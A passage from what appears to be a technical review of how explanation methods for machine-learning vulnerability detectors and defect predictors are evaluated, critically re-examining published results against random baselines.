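The 0.75% figure may mostly reflect how well LineVul picks out vulnerable functions, with little contribution from its attention weights. Big-Vul labels about 5.8% of its functions as vulnerable. If all functions were equally long, a perfect detector that ranked the lines within those functions at random would find 20% of the labelled lines after about 1.2% of the code, compared with 20% of the code if all lines were read in random order. *X-LocVul* (2026) also notes that good predictions about functions don't guarantee that a model can reliably locate the faulty lines.

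### Tests on vulnerability detectors

IVDetect, an early detector with built-in explanations, uses GNNExplainer to select statements from a function's graph. Li and colleagues trained the detector on the Devign and ReVeal datasets and tested its explanations on Big-Vul. They leniently counted an explanation as correct if it included at least one statement that the fix had changed or that was connected to an added line. The table shows the share of correct explanations for GNNExplainer and two alternatives.

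| Statements highlighted | GNNExplainer | Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 67% | 65% |
| Mean first rank | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The largest improvement the paper reports, 400%, comes from the first row, where accuracy rose from 1% to 5%. At the default setting of five statements, GNNExplainer was eight percentage points ahead.

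The experiment had no random baseline, so it is hard to say whether 67% is good. If the rule accepted five of the 30 statements in a function, five random picks would include at least one accepted statement 63% of the time. Li and colleagues also used the changed statements in 80% of the correctly flagged functions as training labels for the explanation step, so the result may partly reflect where fixes usually occur, not only what the detector relied on.

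Cheng and colleagues tested the same explainer and detector on Big-Vul with a random baseline. They used nearly the same labelling rule but measured recall, so finding one relevant statement was no longer enough for a full score. GNNExplainer did only 1% to 4% better than random selection.

That was one part of a much larger experiment with ten explainers and seven detectors. For the token-based detectors (TokenLSTM, SySeVR and VulDeePecker), they tested SHAP, LIME, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLift, which resembles LRP but measures contributions relative to a reference input. For the graph-based detectors (DeepWuKong, IVDetect, Reveal and Devign), they tested a graph version of DeepLift and four others:

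- GNNExplainer, which learns a separate mask for each graph.
- PGExplainer, which trains a network to predict the masks.
- GradCAM, which uses gradients at the detector's last graph layer.
- GNN-LRP, which divides the prediction among paths through the graph.

Each explainer picked one, three, five or seven tokens or nodes. On SARD, Cheng and colleagues measured recall separately for triggering lines and fixing lines, and averaged the results over six types of weakness. Big-Vul has no labels for triggering lines, so they measured recall only for fixing lines there. The table shows how many of the tokens in fixing lines each explainer found when it picked seven.

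| Explainer | TokenLSTM, SARD | SySeVR, SARD | VulDeePecker, SARD | TokenLSTM, Big-Vul | SySeVR, Big-Vul | VulDeePecker, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 23% | 24% | 28% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| LIME | 17% | 21% | 23% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 17% | 19% | 23% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| LRP | 17% | 18% | 23% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| DeepLift | 22% | 25% | 11% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Random | 11% | 15% | 18% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
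| Best possible | 85% | 86% | 83% | 30% | 28% | 23% |

On SARD, nearly every explainer beat random selection but stayed far below the best possible score. On Big-Vul, nine of the 15 explainer-detector combinations did no better than random selection, and only SHAP beat random selection for all three detectors.

Token recall may understate how useful the explanations are. Suppose the 20-line function has 200 tokens and each of its two faulty lines has 20. An explanation that highlights one token in each faulty line would direct a developer to both lines, but its token recall would be only 5%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that how best to measure coverage for token-based detectors is an open question. The random baseline is also measured in tokens, so the comparison with chance is still fair.

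The graph explainers had higher scores but were less consistent. GradCAM found about 80% of the triggering lines for DeepWuKong, the best result for such lines, but did worse for Reveal. In most cases, the other four explainers found fewer triggering lines than random selection. For fixing lines on SARD, GNN-LRP scored 82% for IVDetect but much lower for the other three detectors. On Big-Vul, all five explainers scored well below random selection for Reveal and Devign. Scores that low mean that an explainer systematically favours clean code, either because the detector does or because of how the explainer works.

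These results had little relation to fidelity. DeepLift had the highest fidelity+ of the five on DeepWuKong and Reveal, yet found fewer triggering lines than random selection. For GNNExplainer on IVDetect, fidelity on SARD stayed between 74% and 92%, while coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for fixing lines.

Those ranges may be wide because coverage rises as an explanation gets longer, rather than because GNNExplainer was erratic. In a later test on part of SARD, its highest-ranked node covered only 3% of the triggering lines, but masking that node lowered IVDetect's score by 0.90 on average. With seven nodes, coverage rose to 68% and the drop in score shrank to 0.57. So the node that mattered most to IVDetect was rarely the one where the fault takes effect.

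Chu and colleagues compared CFExplainer, which looks for the smallest change to the code graph that flips the detector's prediction, with six other explainers on Big-Vul. They built four detectors, each on a different graph neural network (GCN, GGNN, GIN and GraphConv). Each explainer selected eight edges, and the statements in the resulting subgraph were its explanation. Only statements that the fix had deleted or modified counted as correct.

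| Average F1 | GCN | GGNN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFExplainer | 17.8% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| GNNExplainer | 17.3% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| GNN-LRP | 16.5% | 17.8% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| SubgraphX | 13.8% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |

The paper reports that CFExplainer improves F1 by an average of 7% to 20% over all six alternatives, including weak ones such as SubgraphX. Compared with the best alternative for each detector, it was ahead by at most about half a percentage point, and it was slightly behind on GGNN.

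Precision was between 11% and 14% for all seven explainers on all four detectors, so about seven in eight highlighted statements were unchanged by the fix. If fixes changed an average of one in eight statements, none of the explainers would be clearly better than chance. Chu and colleagues included no random baseline to rule this out.

Removing CFExplainer's explanations from the graph flipped the model's prediction more often than removing those of the other explainers, which is unsurprising because CFExplainer searches for such changes.

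In *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested six of these graph explainers on DeepWuKong, Devign, IVDetect and Reveal. They assessed effectiveness, stability when the detector's parameters change slightly, and robustness, meaning consistent explanations for similar vulnerabilities. The explainers performed poorly on all three. Those that work by altering the input were the most stable, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the fact that they don't depend on the detector's internals. However, an explainer that ignored the detector altogether would be perfectly stable.

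### Newer detectors based on language models

Most of the detectors in these experiments date from before 2022, and Cheng and colleagues say their results do not cover detectors based on large language models. Pintore and colleagues studied newer, transformer-based detectors, including LineVul. They introduced a measure called Detection Alignment and applied it to attention weights and integrated gradients. They wanted to expose detectors that rely on spurious correlations, so they treated a poor match mainly as evidence about the detector. Using two kinds of attribution makes that interpretation safer, because the two are less likely to share a flaw.

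Many newer systems name the faulty lines directly instead of explaining a detector's score. In *From Trace to Line*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent evidence from running the program, such as crash points and stack traces. On 50 expert-verified cases from real projects, its line-level localisation rate was up to 54.8%. This measures how well the agent finds faults, but doesn't show why another detector flagged a function.

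A language model can also write a line that does not exist in the code. LocVul therefore matches the model's text to the source after generation. *X-LocVul* examines how often the generated text differs from the source and, separately, whether forcing it to match a real line makes the location more accurate. The distinction matters for scoring because the closest real line could be a labelled one by chance.

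### A bad explainer or a bad detector?

Comparing the match with fidelity can help show whether a poor match comes from the explainer or the detector. When Cheng and colleagues used LIME to explain VulDeePecker on Big-Vul, masking LIME's top seven tokens lowered the vulnerability score by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. Yet those seven tokens covered 3% of the tokens in fixing lines, the same as random selection. LIME had apparently found code that affected VulDeePecker's score but wasn't part of the labelled fault.

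Cheng and colleagues conclude instead that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explanations of vulnerability detectors, because it had so little relation to line coverage. This makes sense if the only purpose of an explanation is to locate the vulnerability. But if the purpose is to show what the detector relies on, we should expect high fidelity and low coverage whenever the detector has learned an artefact.

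When explainers miss the faulty line in a function, the evaluator can check whether that line influenced the model by scoring the fixed version. For example, Reveal correctly flagged a function in curl, a tool for transferring data, whose fix only changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1` on line 26. None of five explainers highlighted that line. If Reveal gives the fixed function the same score, the fault did not influence its prediction, and the explainers correctly omitted the line. If the score falls sharply, they missed something important. The fixed version is valid code, so this test also avoids the problem of broken inputs.

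Cheng and colleagues used three experiments to separate the explainer's errors from the detector's.

#### Retraining on near-identical pairs

They retrained Reveal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM on matched pairs of vulnerable and fixed SARD functions. After this retraining, accurate explainers should highlight more fixing lines. The table shows the results for Reveal with seven nodes, before and after retraining.

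| Explainer | Fixing lines found | Triggering lines found | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 73% → 80% | 75% → 41% | 0.74 → 0.51 |
| GradCAM | 40% → 68% | 61% → 40% | 0.45 → 0.21 |
| GNN-LRP | 73% → 80% | 64% → 62% | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| GNNExplainer | 57% → 56% | 56% → 54% | 0.31 → 0.14 |
| PGExplainer | 65% → 50% | 73% → 17% | 0.42 → 0.11 |

The three explainers that use gradients or divide up the prediction found more fixing lines, as expected if they reflected the change in the detector. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn masks, did not. For TokenLSTM, every explainer except DeepLift improved, with SHAP rising from 21% to 34%. The results for IVDetect were less clear. GradCAM and GNN-LRP improved slightly, PGExplainer also improved, and DeepLift got worse.

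The weak point is the assumption that retraining made the detectors rely more on fixing lines. Cheng and colleagues checked this by masking all the fixing lines at once. After retraining, the drop in score from masking grew from 0.21 to 0.30 for IVDetect and from 0.53 to 0.59 for TokenLSTM, but shrank from 0.18 to 0.15 for Reveal. Masking the triggering lines also lowered Reveal's score less after retraining (0.04, down from 0.09), so the fixing lines became more important to Reveal relative to the triggering lines. Cheng and colleagues caution that masking may not reliably measure how much a detector relies on particular lines.

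#### Edits unrelated to the fault

Next, they made 100 random edits to each correctly flagged function, masking one to three tokens or nodes at a time. Among the edits that flipped the verdict to "not vulnerable", they counted those that touched neither a fixing line nor a triggering line:

$$\text{unrelated share}=\frac{\text{verdict-flipping edits that touch no labelled line}}{\text{all verdict-flipping edits}}$$

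This share ranged from 43% for VulDeePecker to 90% for IVDetect. These figures show that unrelated code can change a verdict, but they need to be compared with a baseline. In the 20-line example, masking one, two or three random lines misses both labelled lines about 81% of the time on average, so a detector that reacted equally to every edit would have an unrelated share of about 81%. Reveal and TokenLSTM each had a share of 78%. This could mean that they react almost equally to edits of faulty lines and other lines, or that the labelled lines make up a larger part of the functions than in this example.

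The unrelated share also doesn't measure how often verdicts flip. A detector that changes its verdict after two of 100 edits can have the same share as one that changes it after 60. The share depends on the functions tested too, since the same IVDetect model had a share of 90% on the full test data but 26% on the subset used for the retraining experiment.

#### Hand-written fixes

The strongest evidence against the detectors comes from fixes that they had not seen in training. Cheng and colleagues manually repaired 100 correctly flagged functions from each of the six SARD subsets. In the function that copies too many bytes from `data` to `dest`, they shrank `dest` or copied only 50 bytes instead of enlarging `data`. They used only tokens that already occurred in SARD, so unfamiliar tokens could not explain a wrong verdict. The last two columns show the share of fixed functions that each detector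 correctly judged safe.

| Detector | Unrelated share of flips | SARD's own fixes | Hand-written fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWuKong | 71% | 97% | 10% |
| Devign | 57% | 89% | 20% |
| IVDetect | 90% | 92% | 32% |
| Reveal | 78% | 74% | 19% |
| SySeVR | 66% | 98% | 19% |
| TokenLSTM | 78% | 95% | 11% |
| VulDeePecker | 43% | 86% | 14% |

The detectors had evidently learned what SARD's fixes look like, but not what makes a copy safe. If such a detector flags the buffer function because line 3 contains `50` instead of `100`, an explanation that highlights line 3 is faithful and matches a fixing line. But the detector would still flag the function after a developer repaired it by changing line 9. A good match therefore doesn't prove that the detector identified the fault.

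DeepWuKong had learned an even less relevant cue. A flaw in how it replaces names with symbols gave the same variable different symbols in the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly at first, but got both wrong after Cheng and colleagues changed the order of the variables.

#### Making the detector more robust

Another way to separate the two is to improve the detector and keep the explainer the same. In *Coca*, Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to produce similar internal representations for versions of a function that behave identically but differ in details such as variable names or loop type. They then compared explanations of the original detectors with those of the more robust ones on 10,000 correctly flagged functions from D2A, where the labels cover the path to the point where the fault takes effect.

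For the method from IVDetect, precision rose from 33% to 40%, recall from 24% to 32%, and overlap from 17% to 25%. P2IM, a program-reduction method like SIVAND, improved on all three measures for each of three detectors, with its overlap for Reveal rising from 29% to 36%. Since the explainers had not changed, part of the original mismatch probably came from the detectors. D2A's many wrong labels and near-copies make the size of the improvement uncertain.

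The explainers are probably at fault as well. For the same detector, DeepWuKong, GradCAM found most of the triggering lines while other explainers did worse than random selection. A bad detector alone wouldn't produce such wide differences, although explainers can also legitimately highlight different parts of what a detector used.

### Only correctly flagged functions

All these vulnerability experiments scored explanations only for vulnerable functions the detector had flagged. Cheng and colleagues argue that safe code has no vulnerability to locate, and that locating one is irrelevant if the detector has missed it. Chu and colleagues add that it would be unfair to judge an explainer on code the detector had wrongly flagged. Li and colleagues had a practical reason, which was that functions without a fix have no changed statements to compare the explanations with.

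These are good reasons not to use line matching on false alarms, but the explanations for most of a developer's alarms then go untested. On Big-Vul, IVDetect had a precision of 23%, so 77 of every 100 functions it flagged were false alarms according to the labels. For those 77, the developer needs an explanation that makes the model's mistake easy to recognise. An explainer that highlights a plausible but harmless `memcpy` could waste a lot of the developer's time without lowering its line-matching score.

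Evaluators can still test explanations of false alarms in other ways. Fidelity can be measured for any flagged function, whatever its label, and an experiment with developers can measure how quickly and accurately they dismiss the alarm. Comparing explanations of true and false alarms would also be useful, because if the explanations look alike, developers can't use them to tell which alarms are false.

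Scoring explanations only on correctly detected functions also distorts comparisons between detectors, because each detector is scored on a different set of functions. Suppose detector A flags ten of 100 vulnerable functions and its explanations point to the fault in nine. Detector B flags 80, and its explanations point to the fault in 60. A scores 90% and B only 75%, although B's explanations point to more than six times as many faults. For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can test explanations on the functions that both detectors flagged, and also report the share of all vulnerable functions that received both a correct verdict and a correct explanation, which here is 9% for A and 60% for B.

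## Repeatability and agreement in explanations of defect predictors

Line matching doesn't work for defect predictors that use metrics, so researchers have mostly checked whether the predictors' explanations stay the same when something else changes. They call this "consistency", "stability" or "reliability", but those words cover three different tests.

| Test | What changes | What a difference can mean |
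|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the explainer's random numbers | The explainer is unstable |
| Agreement between models | The target model or its training data | The explainer is unstable, or the models use different metrics |
| Agreement between explainers | The explainer | At least one explainer is wrong, or they measure different things |

None of these tests measures faithfulness, since an explainer that always gave the same ranking would pass the first two perfectly.

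### The same model, explained again

Jiarpakdee and colleagues tested repeatability on their 32 releases with six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, random forest and a neural network. They randomly picked one test file, ran each explainer on it 100 times, and compared the rank of each metric across the runs. LIME's ranks differed by a median of 7 places in a ranking of 22 to 27 metrics. BreakDown and a tuned version of LIME gave the same explanation every time.

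A difference of 7 ranks may or may not be serious, depending on what the number measures. If two rankings order 25 metrics at random, the median difference in a metric's rank is also 7. So if 7 is the typical difference between two runs, LIME's order was no more repeatable than a random order. But the same paper reports a median difference of 20 between explanations of different files. That is far too large to be a typical difference between two rankings, so it is probably the widest gap across many files. If the figure for repeated runs is also a widest gap, the median metric's rank varied by at most 7 across 100 runs, and any two runs would usually differ by much less.

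The paper's example fits this milder reading. The model rated Destination.java, a file in Apache ActiveMQ, 63% likely to be defective. Two LIME runs on it shared four of their top five metrics, whereas two random sets of five would share one on average. But the number of active developers fell from first to fourth and the number of major authors became first, so a developer who looked only at the top reason would have seen a different one in each run.

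The tuned version of LIME tries different numbers of altered copies of the file, from 100 to 10,000, and keeps the number that gives LIME's simple local model the best fit. This improved $R^2$ by 8% on average. Its perfect repeatability comes from a separate change, a fixed random seed, which makes it draw the same copies on every run. Even an explainer that picked metrics at random would repeat perfectly with a fixed seed. Another seed might give a different explanation, and the developer could not tell. Running LIME with several seeds and reporting how often each metric makes the top ten would be more informative. BreakDown uses no random numbers, so its explanations were bound to repeat.

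Jiarpakdee and colleagues also combined the explanations of individual files into one ranking of metrics and compared it with the ranking for the whole model. The two top tens shared a median of 7 metrics for LIME, 10 for tuned LIME and 9 for BreakDown. Random rankings would share about 4. This is modest evidence that the explanations reflect the models on average, though averaging over many files removes much of the noise that a developer would see in a single explanation.

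### What practitioners thought of the explanations

The same study surveyed 20 people with software or IT jobs, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The respondents looked at explanations for files in two releases of Apache Camel. The table shows the share who agreed that the explanations could answer each question, and that such explanations were necessary, useful and able to build appropriate trust in the predictions.

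| Question | Can answer it | Necessary | Useful | Builds trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this file classified as defective instead of clean? | 55% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Why is file A classified as defective and file B as clean? | 50% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Why did this file's classification change between versions? | 65% | 55% | 65% | 70% |

With only 20 participants, 65% is 13 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The participants gave opinions on the explanations but did not use them to find defects. They also had no way to check whether an explanation was faithful to the model.

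In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 60% preferred the diagram of an ordinary decision tree. LIME's colours confused people, because red marked the metrics that pointed towards a clean file. They also complained that BreakDown's charts showed no thresholds for the metrics. The decision tree was easier to read but predicted defects less accurately than the six main classifiers.

The participants rated explanations highest for the question of why a file's classification had changed between versions. If a team retrains its predictor for each release, answering that question means comparing explanations of two different models, so it matters how much explanations change when the model changes.

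### A different model or different training data

Shin and colleagues tested this on the same 32 releases, with LIME and BreakDown. They made four kinds of change:

- They rebalanced the training data, because defective files are rare. Some methods add copies or synthetic examples of defective files, and others remove or merge clean ones.
- They replaced logistic regression with each of five other classifiers.
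- They trained two models on different earlier versions of a project and explained predictions for its latest version.
- They trained two models on different projects and explained predictions for a third.

In each case, they compared the two explanations of every file that both models had predicted to be defective.

They used two measures. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the ten highest-ranked metrics in the two explanations, then

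$$\text{hit\_rate}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{10}\qquad \text{rank\_diff}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\in A}d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between metric $i$'s two ranks, or 10 if the metric is missing from $B$. Identical explanations have a hit_rate of 1 and a rank_diff of 0. If two explanations share six metrics and each of those moves by two ranks, the hit_rate is 0.6 and the rank_diff is $(6\times2+4\times10)/10=5.2$.

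| Change | LIME hit_rate | LIME rank_diff | BreakDown hit_rate | BreakDown rank_diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebalanced training data (average)** | 0.606 | 5.28 | 0.713 | 4.10 |
| Copies of defective files added | 0.641 | 4.89 | 0.769 | 3.51 |
| Synthetic defective files added (SMOTE) | 0.632 | 4.95 | 0.762 | 3.58 |
| Clean files unlike their neighbours removed | 0.608 | 5.33 | 0.692 | 4.29 |
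| Clean files merged into clusters | 0.577 | 5.56 | 0.655 | 4.73 |
| Clean files removed at random | 0.574 | 5.66 | 0.686 | 4.38 |
| **Different classifier (average)** | 0.563 | 5.70 | 0.644 | 4.79 |
| Neural network | 0.613 | 5.33 | 0.681 | 4.34 |
| XGBoost | 0.570 | 5.56 | 0.641 | 4.78 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 5.71 | 0.638 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 0.557 | 5.71 | 0.649 | 4.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.515 | 6.19 | 0.609 | 5.24 |
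| **Different training version** | 0.518 | 6.17 | 0.591 | 5.21 |
| **Different training project** | 0.480 | 6.41 | 0.510 | 5.92 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that both explainers are unreliable. They take a rank_diff of about 5 to mean that half of the metrics changed order, but rank_diff is an average distance, not a count. Most of the rank_diff also repeats the hit_rate. Across projects, 5.2 of LIME's rank_diff of 6.41 comes from the 52% of metrics missing from the other top ten. The metrics in both top tens moved by only about 2.5 ranks on average.

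#### How much agreement to expect by chance

Shin and colleagues give no chance level, so the following calculation is not from their paper. If a model uses $n$ metrics, two random top tens share a fraction $10/n$ of their metrics on average. With 22 to 27 metrics, that is between 0.37 and 0.45, so LIME's hit_rate of 0.480 across projects is close to chance.

The same is true of rank_diff. If two top-ten lists are drawn at random from 25 metrics, each metric in one list has a 40% chance of being in the other, where its rank differs by 3.3 on average. If it is missing, the difference counts as 10. The expected rank_diff for random lists is therefore $0.4\times3.3+0.6\times10\approx7.3$, compared with the measured 6.41.

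This assumes that both models use the same metrics. If the step that removes correlated metrics kept different metrics for different projects, the chance level would be lower, and perfect agreement might be impossible.

Shin and colleagues also repeated the rebalancing experiment with shorter and longer explanations. The hit_rate rose with length, but chance affects how to interpret this result too. The table compares the hit_rates with those expected by chance for 25 metrics, and its last two columns show where each explainer falls between chance and perfect agreement.

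| Metrics shown | Chance | LIME | BreakDown | LIME, above chance | BreakDown, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 40% | 56% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.571 | 0.686 | 37% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.606 | 0.713 | 34% | 52% |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.713 | 0.776 | 28% | 44% |

After this correction, shorter explanations agree more than longer ones. The top-ranked metrics are the most stable, and adding weaker ones raises the raw agreement score mainly because fewer metrics remain on which the explanations can differ.

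#### Is the explainer at fault?

Low agreement between explanations of different models doesn't prove that the explainer is bad, because the models may use different metrics. One model might rely on the number of commits and another on the number of added lines, and both might predict almost equally well. A faithful explainer would then have to give different explanations for the two models.

Some of the results look like what a faithful explainer would produce, because the explanations changed more when the training data changed more. For both LIME and BreakDown, agreement was highest for the two rebalancing methods that kept every original file, lower for those that removed or merged clean files, and lowest when the models came from different projects.

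But an explainer can also exaggerate a small change in the model. In the earlier example of file size and number of authors, BreakDown gave the larger score to the metric it processed second. If two such metrics have nearly equal effects on their own, a tiny change in the model can reverse the order in which BreakDown processes them and swap their scores. SHAP's scores would hardly change.

Logistic regression could help show whether the disagreement comes from the models or from LIME, because the exact contribution of each metric is known. One could train two logistic regressions on different versions of a project and compare their top ten metrics by exact contribution. If these lists also shared only about half of their metrics, the disagreement would come from the models. If they shared nine metrics and LIME's top ten lists shared five, it would come from LIME.

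Disagreement between explanations matters even when the explainer is faithful. A team may use explanations to learn what makes its files defective, for example to decide whether to limit the number of developers per file. If the explanations of two equally accurate models differ, neither explanation is a sound basis for that decision.

### Metrics and root causes

Shin and colleagues also checked explanations against the actual bugs. For the latest version of each of the nine projects, they randomly chose ten files that a logistic regression model had correctly predicted to be defective. They worked out the root causes from the bug reports and patches, then compared these causes with the LIME and BreakDown explanations. None of the explanations for the 90 files reflected the root cause.

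One of their examples is ActiveMQConnection.java, which had two bugs, a wrongly used variable and an incorrect condition. LIME's explanation for the logistic regression listed metrics such as the number of commits, which was 11, above a threshold of 3. For a decision tree, LIME picked ten metrics, only two of which were also in the first list. Neither list could have described the bugs, because a ranking of metrics cannot identify a wrong condition in the code.

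Shin and colleagues call the result natural and expected, because the metrics only capture general statistics about a file. Even a perfect explainer would have scored zero out of 90. The result is a good reason not to present these explanations as diagnoses of a bug, but it doesn't show that LIME or BreakDown misrepresented the model.

### The 2023 version and PyExplainer

In 2023, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues published a revised version of the study, *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, which leaves out the comparison across projects and the check against root causes. The other averages match the original's to three decimal places, but the paper now attributes LIME's results to the tuned version with a fixed seed. This matters because ordinary LIME's randomness would account for part of the disagreement. BreakDown doesn't have this problem, so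 its results are easier to interpret.

The new version adds a survey of 14 graduate students with two to five years of Java experience. They saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction, taken from different models, and rated whether their understanding of the prediction was the same. Twelve students disagreed that their understanding was the same for the question of why a file was classified as defective, 11 for the comparison of two files, and 10 for the change between versions. So the differences are large enough for people to notice. The survey didn't test whether the students would have inspected different code or made worse decisions.

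The revised study also tests PyExplainer on commit-level predictions. PyExplainer creates its altered copies by combining and mutating the metric values of similar commits, then fits a local model made of rules. It gives explanations such as "the commit is risky because it adds more than 95 lines". On data from OpenStack and Qt, it had an average hit_rate of 0.800 and a rank_diff of 4.20 when the training data was rebalanced. When a random forest replaced logistic regression, the values were 0.776 and 4.50.

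These scores look much better than LIME's, but Shin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the commit data had only 15 metrics. By the same calculation as before, two random top tens from 15 metrics share 67% of their metrics on average. PyExplainer's 0.800 is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 34% for LIME and 52% for BreakDown on the file data. The expected rank_diff for random rankings is also lower, at about 5.5. PyExplainer may therefore be no more stable than the other two.

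### Does the advice work, and does it repeat?

PyExplainer's rules can be read as advice. If a commit is risky because it adds more than 95 lines, adding fewer lines should lower the risk. The PyExplainer paper uses this to test fidelity rather than agreement, by moving each metric in an explanation past its threshold by one standard deviation and checking whether the prediction flips.

Awal and Roy (2024), in *EvaluateXAI*, extended the test to six measures, the first two of which came from PyExplainer's own evaluation.

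| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| %Reversed | Share of predictions that flip after the metrics change |
| %Prob_diff | How far the predicted probability moves in the expected direction |
| PCPD | Share of defective commits whose risk score falls after a change meant to lower it |
| PCPI | Share of defective commits whose risk score rises after a change meant to raise it |
| NCPD | Share of clean commits whose risk score falls after a change meant to lower it |
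| NCPI | Share of clean commits whose risk score rises after a change meant to raise it |

They applied these measures to PyExplainer and LIME with seven kinds of model and five datasets, and moved the metrics by one, two or three standard deviations. Three datasets were about defects, one about detecting copied code across programming languages, and one about recognising useful code review comments.

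In one example, the model gave a commit a risk score of 77%, and PyExplainer produced four different explanations for it in ten runs. One attributed the risk to the commit having fewer than 11 lines of code, another to it having more than 11, and in one run PyExplainer gave no explanation. According to the first explanation, adding lines should have lowered the risk and removing them should have raised it. But raising the number of lines from 11 to 21 left the risk at 77%, and lowering it to 1 reduced the risk to 68%. LIME produced two different explanations in ten runs.

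#### Whether the predicted risk changes as expected

For correct predictions on a dataset of mobile apps, following the advice rarely reversed the prediction. %Reversed was below 20% for PyExplainer and below 29% for LIME with most models. For wrong predictions, changes of one standard deviation reversed 61% to 88% of predictions with PyExplainer and 63% to 82% with LIME.

Awal and Roy take this to mean that the explanations are more reliable when the model is wrong. A simpler explanation is that wrong predictions tend to be closer to the threshold, where almost any change can flip them. A random baseline would help distinguish the two. If moving randomly chosen metrics by one standard deviation also flipped 60% of the wrong predictions, the flips would be weak evidence that the explanations are reliable.

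They also conclude that the explainers are often unreliable because no measure reached 100%. That standard is too strict, because models built from decision trees respond in steps, so a metric can change considerably without affecting the output, even if it matters elsewhere. Some of the changes are also impossible. Awal and Roy point out that subtracting a standard deviation of 50 from a threshold of 16 lines gives −34 lines of code. A model's response to such a file is little evidence for or against an explanation. The individual reversals are stronger evidence of unreliability, because a risk score that falls when the rule implies it should rise directly contradicts the explanation.

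The test measures only how the model responds, so advice that passes it may not reduce real defects either. For example, a developer could lower the predicted risk by splitting one commit into three without removing any bugs.

#### Whether the results repeat

Awal and Roy report inconsistent explanations in 86.11% of combinations for PyExplainer and 77.78% for LIME. These are percentages of statistical tests, not of explanations that changed. Of 36 tests for each tool, 31 for PyExplainer and 28 for LIME found a significant difference in %Prob_diff between two runs. The 36 tests cover two models, two datasets, three sizes of change and three pairs of runs. The two datasets, on copied code and review comments, were the ones unrelated to defects.

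A significant difference can also be tiny when the sample is large, and the test set for copied code had 3,101 examples. Awal and Roy measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither run tends to give higher values and 1 when every value in one run is higher than every value in the other. They treated anything below 0.147 as negligible. All of LIME's differences were 0.07 or less. PyExplainer's were also negligible for the random forest but reached 0.34 for logistic regression. So LIME's 77.78% is evidence that its runs differed detectably, but not that the differences would matter to a user.

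The test can also miss real instability. If one run produces good advice for file A and bad advice for file B, and the next run does the reverse, the overall distribution may hardly change.

Awal and Roy also tested repeatability on defect data, with 500 examples and 100 runs. PyExplainer's results varied on every measure in this test. LIME's four measures of direction stayed the same from run to run, although %Reversed varied for some models. This fits with the LIME runs on Destination.java, where the order of the metrics changed but most of the top five stayed in the top five. LIME's advice about whether to raise or lower a metric appears more repeatable than its ranking of the metrics.

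### Rankings for the whole model

Many defect studies rank metrics by their importance to the whole model instead of explaining predictions for single files. Researchers use these rankings to draw general conclusions, for example that ownership matters more than size. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether measures from social network analysis are related to defects. One used the coefficients of a logistic regression and the other used a general-purpose importance method, so the disagreement might come from the methods rather than the software.

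Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues, in *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, describe this case and report that only four of 29 earlier studies gave a reason for their choice of method. They compared importance rankings on 18 defect datasets. Some methods, such as those built into random forests, work with only one kind of classifier. The other two, SHAP and permutation importance, work with any classifier. Permutation importance shuffles a metric's values and measures how much worse the model predicts.

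SHAP and permutation importance agreed strongly on nearly every dataset. Both agreed less with the classifier-specific methods, and for two of the five classifiers (a decision tree and a neural network), even the most important metric usually differed.

The classifier-specific methods agreed least with each other. The five methods did not all give the same top metric on any dataset. Their top-three overlap, which is the number of metrics in all five top threes divided by the number in at least one, was never above 0.40 and was zero on five datasets. This measure is strict, because a single method that differs from the rest can reduce it to zero. The comparison also changes the classifier and the importance method together, so it can't show which caused the disagreement.

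To find out why the methods disagree, Rajbahadur and colleagues created a dataset of 1,500 examples with known answers. Five features affected the outcome and six were noise. In the first version, the probability of a defect depended on

$$y=20x_1+10x_2+5x_3+2.5x_4+0.5x_5$$

and every method put $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at the top in the correct order. In the second version, the features also interacted:

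$$y'=y+x_1x_3+x_2x_3+x_1x_2$$

The classifier-specific methods no longer shared any top-three features, while SHAP and permutation importance still agreed perfectly. Interactions are common in real defect data. All 18 datasets had at least two metrics that interacted noticeably with the rest.

Rajbahadur and colleagues conclude that interactions don't affect SHAP or permutation importance. The agreement between the two methods alone can't prove this, because interactions could change both rankings in the same way. But the experiment shows that the classifier-specific methods can disagree even without the messiness of real data.

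They recommend removing interactions where possible, using a filter that keeps metrics closely related to defects but only weakly related to each other. This brought the classifier-specific rankings closer to those of SHAP and permutation importance. Agreement among the classifier-specific methods improved much less, and all five ranked the same metric first on only four of the 18 datasets. Part of any improvement may be due to chance, because the filter leaves fewer metrics to rank. The rankings also describe a new model trained on the remaining metrics, so they don't resolve a disagreement about the original model.

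### Different explainers for the same prediction

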